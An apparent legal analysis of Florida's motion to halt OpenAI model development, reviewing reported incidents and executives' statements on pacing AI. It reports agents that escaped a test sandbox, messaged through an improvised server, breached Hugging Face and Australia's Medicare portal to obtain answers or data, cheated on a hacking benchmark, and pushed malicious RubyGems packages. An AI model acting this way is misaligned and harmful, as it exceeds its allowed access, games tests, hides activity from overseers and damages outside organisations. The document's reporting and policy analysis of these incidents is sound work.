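Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. The models were not supposed to have internet access.

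OpenAI describes what happened in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents got out of the isolated test environment, exchanged messages through an internal server, and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

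The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They reached internal credentials, a database, and five customer datasets apparently related to the test, according to Dubach (2026) in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped any software the agents altered. The agents also used four accounts on other online services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

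Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

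OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and others getting online without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the server, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI has since locked away the research model, delayed some training and isolated its test systems more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. The rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

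OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, since the company improved its methods with hindsight from the incident. The estimate also helps Florida in one respect, because OpenAI already monitored much of its other work in this way but had not extended the monitoring to a test of its models' hacking skills.

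### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems distributes packages of code written in the Ruby programming language. On 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it, according to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). The May campaign included more than 2,000 packages in total, according to *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026).

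The agents seem to have been doing research. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that many of the packages used RubyDoc, a related documentation site, to collect public data from British government websites. The agents also tried to steal the keys that let users' programs log in to RubyGems, and Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded. The clearest harm was disruption to RubyGems, which stopped accepting new users for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026).

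RubyGems' own staff noticed the attack as it happened, but outside researchers, Kitts and colleagues, linked it to OpenAI only in September. Many packages had "oai" in the name, author field or email address, but anyone could have put it there. Stronger evidence is that the agents looked for similar files, and used similar tricks, to agents that had filled a dormant German wiki with posts. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The researchers had only the public packages, not the agents' written reasoning, so their attribution is a strong inference rather than an established fact.

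Willison notes that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack, so the company had either failed to find the attack in its records or found it and did not report it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. OpenAI introduced the framework later in September, along with six incident reports.

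### The US government websites

The evidence is weakest on the agents' use of government websites, which was unexpected but is hard to call hacking. On 25 September, three days before Florida filed the motion, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the agents saw only public information, and that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to the agency's systems.

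The same day, the AI research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. The lab published the details two days after the motion in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June, the agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests, including one crude, failed attempt to get around its filters. They were probably answering a question from a public test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to students bullied over race. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

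Cable and colleagues also describe agents probing sites across the federal government and in five states. Most of this was aggressive data collection that fell short of hacking, and they found no case of agents reaching information that wasn't already public. Some of the activity can't be clearly attributed to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings. Florida refers to attempted hacks in the plural, but the report describes only one attempt on a US site, the Education Department case. It describes one other attempt, on a Canadian archive, which the researchers do not confidently attribute to OpenAI.

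### Australia's Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

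OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese similarly said the portal holds non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. Uthmeier's video cited agents that broke into a government health care system, according to *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*. That description is accurate but incomplete, and listeners could easily have thought that medical files were stolen.

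OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach reflects worse on the company than the damage the breach caused. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. It didn't tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until 19 September.

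### Tens of thousands of incidents

Two days before the motion, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources counted as an incident any case in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples included getting around guardrails, leaving a closed test environment, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring.

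The definition is broad enough to cover failed attempts, and some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. Walker and Lotz mention the lack of known harm in their report on the motion, but it is not clear whether Florida told the judge about it.

AI companies also run so many tests that even a low rate of misbehavior produces many incidents. In one experiment, where the task was impossible to complete inside the test environment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to leave that environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. Mills's sources gave this explanation. In its quoted statement, OpenAI neither disputed nor explained the figure; a spokesperson said that the company had paused work for safety before and expected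 to do so again.

The figure is of limited use in a case against OpenAI alone, because nobody has said how many of the incidents were Anthropic's. A more useful number for Florida became public after it filed. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Both the agents and the count are OpenAI's own. But the company says a notice does not necessarily mean a security incident took place, since it may only point out a weakness the organization might want to fix.

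### What OpenAI has admitted

OpenAI has admitted the breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and courts generally let one side use the other's own statements against it. Florida therefore has a solid basis for saying that agents broke into outside systems without any person telling them to. The claims about the RubyGems attack and the attempt on the Education Department still depend on outside researchers' inferences, and the figure of tens of thousands depends on anonymous sources whom OpenAI's lawyers can't question.

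Besides admitting the facts, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make possible loss-of-control incidents, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the motion, the state says OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT is an "existential risk" to humankind. The four incidents don't come close to showing such a risk. Hugging Face contained the intruders, and OpenAI shut down the agents once it found them.

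Florida has stronger evidence for its claim, reported by Sutton, that some of the incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face learned within two weeks who had attacked it, but the Australian agency waited almost 12 weeks to find out, the Education Department 14 weeks and RubyGems four months. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, but Hugging Face detected its own intruders, and outside researchers uncovered OpenAI's apparent role in the other two cases. Outsiders repeatedly noticed things that the company had missed or had not reported, which may be the state's best argument for making the guardrails independent.

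### Test systems and the ChatGPT that Floridians use

The agents in these incidents were internal systems in training or testing and were not answering ChatGPT users. OpenAI has said that the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases lacked the safeguards of its public products. After the Hugging Face breach, the company measured how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software.

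OpenAI made this measurement itself, on one test, and a hundredfold reduction does not eliminate the problem. The Hugging Face breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem was not confined to the research model. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the breach shows a Florida teenager is in danger when using ChatGPT for homework.

Mills reports, in the article that Florida cites, that OpenAI's internal agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Florida's lawyers could use this to argue that unsafe development directly harms consumers, even those who never used an experimental agent. It is not publicly known whether any of the images came from Florida.

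No one has publicly identified a Florida victim of the four main incidents. Cable and colleagues list websites of five other states: California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. Floridians who write Ruby code may have been unable to register with RubyGems for a few days in May, but that is a slight injury on which to base an order against a whole company's research.

### Is the danger continuing?

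An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so past incidents matter mainly as evidence of what is likely to happen next. The timing favors OpenAI, which announced its new monitoring rules on 26 August, after the RubyGems attack in May, the Medicare breach and the attempt on the Education Department in June, and the Hugging Face breach in July. Florida has shown what could happen under the old controls, but it would need more evidence to show that the new ones don't work.

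The motion gives some evidence that OpenAI's work is dangerous. OpenAI paused training and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra a month after it announced the new rules, so it evidently did not consider the problem solved.

The lack of known incidents since August is not very reassuring either, given how long the earlier ones took to surface. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and has said this could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Altman said the review had been slower than the company would have liked. People in the industry disagree about what it will find. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off caused by unusual testing, while other AI executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behavior.

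It is reasonable to expect more incidents of some kind, but they are less certain to be serious, because OpenAI's review has so far found nothing worse than the Hugging Face breach. Florida will also have to meet a separate legal test by showing that the harm would be irreparable.

### One order or two?

Besides making allegations about children's data and age checks, Florida quotes researchers who tested how the chatbot treats young users. Their first reaction was "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails" (Walker and Lotz give the passage). Those guardrails are limits on what a chatbot will tell a teenager. They are separate from the network isolation and monitoring that were missing in the Hugging Face case, and a company could do well at one and badly at the other.

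The two bodies of evidence therefore support different orders, and the judge could grant either one without the other. Keeping every Florida teenager off ChatGPT would not have helped Hugging Face, and halting new models would not fix the faults the state alleges in the current ChatGPT.

Florida argues that the chatbot and agent evidence belong together because OpenAI can't properly regulate either technology. That is a plausible reading of the facts, but it is closer to a judgment of the company's character than to proof that a particular practice will cause a particular harm. A loosely worded ban on development might also stop tests that a safety order should encourage, such as the hacking test, which OpenAI was running to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they needed.

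The alleged rush to launch GPT-4o more clearly links OpenAI's development work to consumer harm. If people were harmed because OpenAI tested that model too little, a failure in development injured consumers in the way the lawsuit describes. That would support requiring independent tests before OpenAI releases a new model to the public in Florida, but it would not justify stopping all development. The testing requirement also would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was never going to release the model mainly responsible.

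## Have OpenAI's own people called for such limits?

OpenAI's leaders had called for slower and more closely supervised AI development before Florida filed its motion. Two months later they proposed limits that resemble the state's condition on new models. None of them has publicly asked a court to limit OpenAI alone, but Florida's lawyers treat those calls as nearly the same as such a request. They write in the motion that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", Stan reports.

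The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. If OpenAI opposes the order, Florida can use the comparison to argue that a company under commercial pressure would naturally resist limits it had asked for. But OpenAI's requests were much vaguer than the exact instructions Odysseus gave his crew.

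Florida's argument runs in three steps:

1. OpenAI concedes that its technology could be catastrophic.
2. Its leaders want limits on AI development and have asked governments to help set them.
3. OpenAI therefore has no real objection to a court order imposing such limits.

The evidence gets weaker at each step.

### Has OpenAI conceded the danger?

Florida quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published that day, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as his own beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

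Christiano worries that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, and progress could accelerate until AI was far more capable than people (superintelligence). Companies also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to resist human control and hide what they have done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than theoretical. Without better methods for making AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment), he expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence and that most of them could die.

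*Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, a press report on the motion, quotes a shortened version of Christiano's statement in which he doubts that OpenAI is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that about "the AI industry in general, including OpenAI", and also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular. Either Florida's lawyers or the reporter could have shortened the quotation. If the motion uses the short version, OpenAI's lawyers will probably show the judge the full one.

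The state's other witness, Jacob Coxon, wrote on X on 8 September that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, in the line Florida quotes, that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". The same press report correctly describes him as a former OpenAI researcher but omits his more recent job. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he had just resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. According to PBS (2026), Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, and he accused both of caring more about beating competitors than about safety.

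Coxon had little to gain financially, since he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, Mills reported. But much of his warning concerns what other people told him privately, which a court may not accept as proof of what OpenAI believes. The line Florida quotes also describes a danger but contains no call for any particular limit.

Florida could make better use of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who oversees the kind of work the state wants to limit. In early September he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also hopes, in the same passage, for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). OpenAI could point to another passage, quoted by Willison (2026), where Pachocki argues that the world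 will need powerful AI to defend against other AI, though he also warns there against using that need as "an excuse for recklessness".

Altman has talked about the danger for more than a decade. In 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, a remark repeated in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Its author, a Hawaii resident, had sued OpenAI in federal court on much the same reasoning as Florida. He asked for a temporary restraining order keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show that it had the safety measures it had itself called for. His request was narrower than Florida's because it concerned the use of products in one state, not the development of new models.

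OpenAI's people have therefore conceded a serious danger, but the state goes too far when it says in its motion that they concede an existential risk from ChatGPT itself. Christiano and Pachocki were mainly concerned about more powerful systems that companies might build next. Florida can reply that the danger from future models is the relevant one because it wants to stop the development of new models. That is a good answer for this request, but it does not support the restrictions on the current ChatGPT.

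### Did they ask governments for limits?

Altman's position has changed a great deal since May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). At the same hearing, he said he didn't think NIST, the federal standards agency, needed to set standards for AI development, although it could be helpful (TheWrap, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI ‘Freedom,’ Less Regulation*).

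He had supported special rules for the most powerful systems before that. In 2023, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever discussed how to govern superintelligence. They warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", The Decoder reported. Under that approach, the strictest rules would not have applied to an ordinary ChatGPT update.

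On 17 June 2026, Altman told leaders at the G7 summit in France, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). This is perhaps the closest he came to asking governments to restrain OpenAI. But he proposed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that could set global standards for advanced models, as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) describes.

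In July, employees of the main American AI companies published an open letter about "pacing", or deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, according to Fist and Khan. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. OpenAI posted in support from its official account, and Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

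Sam Altman made his most detailed comments two weeks before the motion. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report of 11 September that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. That weekend he backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier". He accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

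On 14 September Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and wrote that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting to act. Amodei had asked for such an exemption because competitors who agree to slow down together could face claims of illegally restricting competition. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", a reasoned argument that an activity is safe enough, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly.

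Kumar reports in *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'* that Altman also backed independent audits that month. This helps Florida more than his general remarks about pacing do, because the state wants independent guardrails on new models. But an auditor can examine a company's work without the power to stop it, and Altman also said that month that pacing did not mean stopping.

Florida can therefore show that OpenAI's chief executive wanted government rules and some outside checks on the most advanced AI. In his reported remarks, he asked for federal or international standards and cooperation among companies, and did not mention a state court.

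### The proposal of 30 November

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November, two months after Florida filed the motion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

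They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control over the future. They also argued that alignment alone might not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

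This proposal is much closer to Florida's request than anything Altman is known to have said before the motion, because it also makes further development depend on safeguards. The differences are still large:

| | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Florida's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All labs building the most advanced AI | OpenAI and Altman |
| When the condition applies | At each agreed capability threshold | When OpenAI develops a new model |
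| What a developer needs | Evidence of enough safeguards | Independent safety guardrails |
| Who decides whether that is enough | Not stated | Not clear from public accounts |
| Source of the rule | Agreement among labs | A Florida court order |

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). They would presumably object to an order covering every new model, including those well below the first limit.

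The proposed way of measuring capability is also disputed. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied a week later, on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

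Kaplan also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that worries Christiano, so a badly chosen limit could encourage a riskier way of building models. A Florida judge who wanted to restrict only the most capable models would face the same problem of measuring capability, with even less technical help than the companies have.

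Anthropic has adopted some limits of its own. Landymore reports that on 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Two rivals now publicly support restraint, which makes a common rule more plausible, but they had not agreed on one by early December.

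### The outside assessors

OpenAI has meanwhile let outsiders examine more of its work. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. At least one of these groups, Transluce, had embarrassed OpenAI by uncovering the apparent attempt to hack the Education Department's website.

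The agreements help both sides in the case. OpenAI can argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it is already arranging independent scrutiny. Florida can argue that the agreements show such scrutiny is practical, and that a court order would prevent OpenAI from narrowing or ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient. But assessors who publish findings do not necessarily have the authority to approve or block a new model.

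### Would accepting limits mean accepting this order?

OpenAI's most obvious objection is that its leaders want limits on every lab. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind less cautious ones. Christiano likewise called for domestic and international coordination. An order against OpenAI alone could leave the overall danger almost unchanged if its customers and researchers moved to competitors.

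Florida can best answer the claim that a limit on one company is pointless by noting that OpenAI has already accepted the disadvantage of acting alone. Altman said in September that the company would not wait for legislation, and OpenAI then paused its most advanced training "at a real competitive cost". Christiano wrote that individual developers could do a great deal by themselves, including by slowing down when necessary. But this does not show that OpenAI would accept a court order, which it could not lift on its own as it could its pause.

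Coxon did not speak for OpenAI, because he no longer worked there when he wrote his warning. Whether Christiano did is less clear. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a defendant and controls the for-profit company, and he sits on the committee that oversees safety across both. But he called his statement personal, and one director among 11 cannot normally commit an organization to a policy. He is also only a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board, according to the Foundation.

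In November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at about 10% and said developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Florida could quote him in support of a halt, but it could hardly present his view as OpenAI's position.

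Florida can still rely on Altman's own statements, because he is both OpenAI's chief executive and a defendant. OpenAI would also struggle to disown Pachocki's views on safety, because he holds a senior role there. If the judge disregarded Christiano and Coxon entirely, the state would lose some of its most alarming quotations but keep most of its argument that OpenAI's leaders want limits.

The last step is the weakest because supporting a law is different from consenting to an injunction. A defendant ordinarily consents by having its lawyers agree to specific terms in the case. OpenAI has not publicly done this, and it responded to the motion by calling for industry-wide policies. Altman could sincerely want a federal framework and still believe that a judge in Highlands County should not design one.

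Florida could reply that it does not need OpenAI's consent, because judges routinely issue injunctions against unwilling defendants. It can use the statements only to show that the danger is serious and that conditions on development are reasonable. OpenAI writes in its published principles that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The company would therefore find it awkward to tell the judge that any such condition was unthinkable. But it could still object to these particular terms, and the state's lawyers overreach when they write that OpenAI has endorsed them.

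## What must Florida prove to get a temporary injunction?

Florida must show that it will probably win the claim behind each restriction it wants. It must also show that the public would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that no ordinary legal remedy would be enough, and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida has a realistic chance of getting a carefully worded order on advertising. It will probably not get a halt to model development, because its claims are about a product offered to consumers, not about building models.

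### The four-part test

The Florida Supreme Court applied this test in *Florida Department of Health v. Florigrow* (2021), a dispute over medical marijuana licenses. A trial judge had granted a temporary injunction against the state, and the justices threw it out because the company was not likely enough to win. The four requirements are:

- **A substantial likelihood of success.** The state needs good reason to expect victory at trial, which is more than an arguable claim.
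- **Irreparable harm.** The harm must be likely to happen without the order. A mere possibility is not enough.
- **No adequate remedy at law.** "At law" here mostly means money, such as damages or penalties. This requirement overlaps heavily with irreparable harm.
- **The public interest.** The judge considers what the order would do to people outside the case, including those who would lose something by it.

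Florida must prove all four elements, so even very grave harm cannot make up for a weak claim. This is a problem for its request to halt OpenAI's development of new models, because the state's account of the danger is much stronger than its legal claim.

### Does the attorney general face an easier test?

The attorney general probably has less to prove than usual on irreparable harm. Florida's consumer protection law, FDUTPA, lets him sue to stop anyone who has violated it, is violating it or is likely to violate it. The law doesn't mention irreparable harm, so Florida can argue that legislators already considered a violation harmful enough to stop.

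Florida's Third District Court of Appeal similarly held in *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995) that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its general power to protect health, safety and welfare), courts presume irreparable harm and ignore whether other remedies are available. Highlands County is in a different appellate district, but Florida trial judges must follow another district's ruling if their own appeal court has not decided the point. If the judge applies *O'Brien*, Florida only has to prove that it is likely to win and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

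OpenAI could reasonably reply that governments have mostly used this presumption to enforce specific rules, such as zoning codes, where it was fairly clear what the defendant had to do. FDUTPA's ban on "unfair" practices is much vaguer, and whether OpenAI broke it is the main dispute.

The other reply is that Florida's legislators say so in the statute when they want to relax the test. The *Injunctive relief* section of the state's antifreeze law lets a court grant an injunction "notwithstanding the existence of any adequate remedy at law" and without a bond. FDUTPA has no such wording.

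Florida could also point out that federal courts generally do not make the Federal Trade Commission prove irreparable harm when it seeks a preliminary injunction. But FDUTPA tells Florida judges to give great weight to federal decisions on what counts as unfair or deceptive, not on the test for an injunction.

Even with the presumption of irreparable injury, Florida would still have to show a likely violation. The presumption would therefore help much more with advertising, where a violation is easier to show, than with the halt on developing new AI models. The Florida Attorney General's Office has not relied on the presumption alone, since its complaint also alleges irreparable injury.

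FDUTPA also allows the attorney general's department to issue its own order against a violator, with a hearing at least 30 days after serving it, under *Cease and desist orders; procedures* in the 2016 Florida Statutes. The department needs reason to believe that a person has violated or is violating the act, and the order must be in the public interest. This option might have suited the advertising claims, but it fits future models poorly because the provision does not mention violations that are only likely.

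### Notice, evidence and bond

Florida Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610 sets the procedure for temporary injunctions. OpenAI already knows about the motion, so the judge has little reason to act without hearing from the company. At a contested hearing, each side can present witnesses and documents.

Florida will need better evidence at that hearing than it needed to file the lawsuit. The June complaint is not evidence, because nobody swore to it, and much of it repeats news reports. The state could submit affidavits (written statements under oath), but OpenAI could object that it can't cross-examine the people who wrote them. The safest course would be to call the researchers who tested ChatGPT or traced the agents to testify, and to use OpenAI's published admissions.

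A party that wins a temporary injunction must normally post a bond to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, but the judge may excuse the state from posting one. That decision matters little for an order about advertising, but an order halting development could cost OpenAI far more than any state agency would want to guarantee. Without a bond, the company would probably have to absorb those losses even if it later won.

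The order must also give the judge's reasons and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to a pleading or any other document. This is a serious obstacle to the halt. The motion asks for "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The judge could not simply copy that phrase into an order, or tell OpenAI to follow a testing group's published framework, because the order itself would have to contain the standard.

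### The two requests compared

| | No advertising of ChatGPT as safe | No new models without independent guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Main counts | Count III (deception) | Count I (unfair practices, including inadequate testing) and Count X (public nuisance) |
| What the order would stop | Statements OpenAI makes to consumers now | Work inside OpenAI on products it may never sell |
| Evidence needed | The advertisements, and tests showing that they are false for today's ChatGPT | Proof that new models will probably harm Floridians and that the guardrails would prevent it |
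| Strongest point | Likely success | How severe the harm could be |
| Weakest point | Irreparable harm, unless the judge presumes it | Likely success |

#### Advertising

Under the deception count, Florida must prove that an advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable parent, but not that any particular parent believed it. Florida's best example is OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", because a judge can compare it directly with a test in which researchers posing as teenagers got detailed plans for self-injury from the chatbot.

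Other examples are weaker. The state objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", but courts often treat such general boasts as opinion. The Florida Attorney General's Office cites an international study in which chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events, but the study covered several companies' chatbots, and OpenAI has since released new models. The state also quotes wildly false statements from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, but these quotations don't establish how often such answers occur.

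OpenAI will also point to the notice in its chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The state answers that the advertisements contain no such warning. Florida could strengthen its case considerably by testing the current ChatGPT and surveying parents on what they take "safe" to mean.

Irreparable harm is harder to show. If a customer overpaid for an unreliable chatbot, a refund would repair the loss. A refund would not repair an injury to a teenager, but the state would have to connect that injury to the advertising, for example by showing that parents allowed their children to use ChatGPT because of OpenAI's assurances. Judges also tend to doubt that a request is urgent if the party waited to make it. Florida made most of its advertising allegations on 1 June and requested the injunction almost four months later, though the case was in federal court for much of that time.

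The public interest favors the state, since consumers gain nothing from a false safety claim. Another court has already restricted OpenAI's marketing before trial. In February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee barred it from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). She found that the video service Cameo would probably prove trademark infringement. Federal trademark law presumes irreparable harm once a company shows likely infringement, but FDUTPA contains no explicit presumption of that kind.

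A ban on calling ChatGPT "safe" could mean many things, so it would be harder to follow than an order to stop using the name "cameo." Florida would do better to list the specific claims it wants stopped. For instance, the judge could forbid OpenAI to tell Floridians that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers unless the company also discloses the failures testers found.

#### The halt to development

According to Slashdot, Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and says the company could lay waste to global civilization. No damages award could repair that, so if the harm is likely, it is irreparable.

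The difficulty for Florida is showing that the harm is likely. The state writes in its motion that only "the grace of the Almighty" has kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid, thereby acknowledging that neither has happened. It would need an expert to explain how a model now in development could cause such an event, how probable that is, and why OpenAI's new monitoring would not stop it.

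Florida must show that irreparable harm is likely, and its courts have no established rule that a small chance of an enormous harm is enough. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk of losing control of AI within a year therefore might not meet this standard, even though many people would consider a 4% chance of catastrophe an excellent reason to stop.

Florida's timing is better on the agent incidents than on advertising. It learned of most of the incidents after filing the lawsuit, and of some only days before the motion, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that Florida delayed acting on them.

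The public interest is a closer question. A halt might prevent serious accidents, but it would also deny people in every state any benefits of a new model, including in medicine or cybersecurity. The attorney general's view of the public interest deserves some weight, but the judge must decide independently.

### Can claims about ChatGPT support an order about future models?

They can support some orders about future models, but probably not the one that Florida wants.

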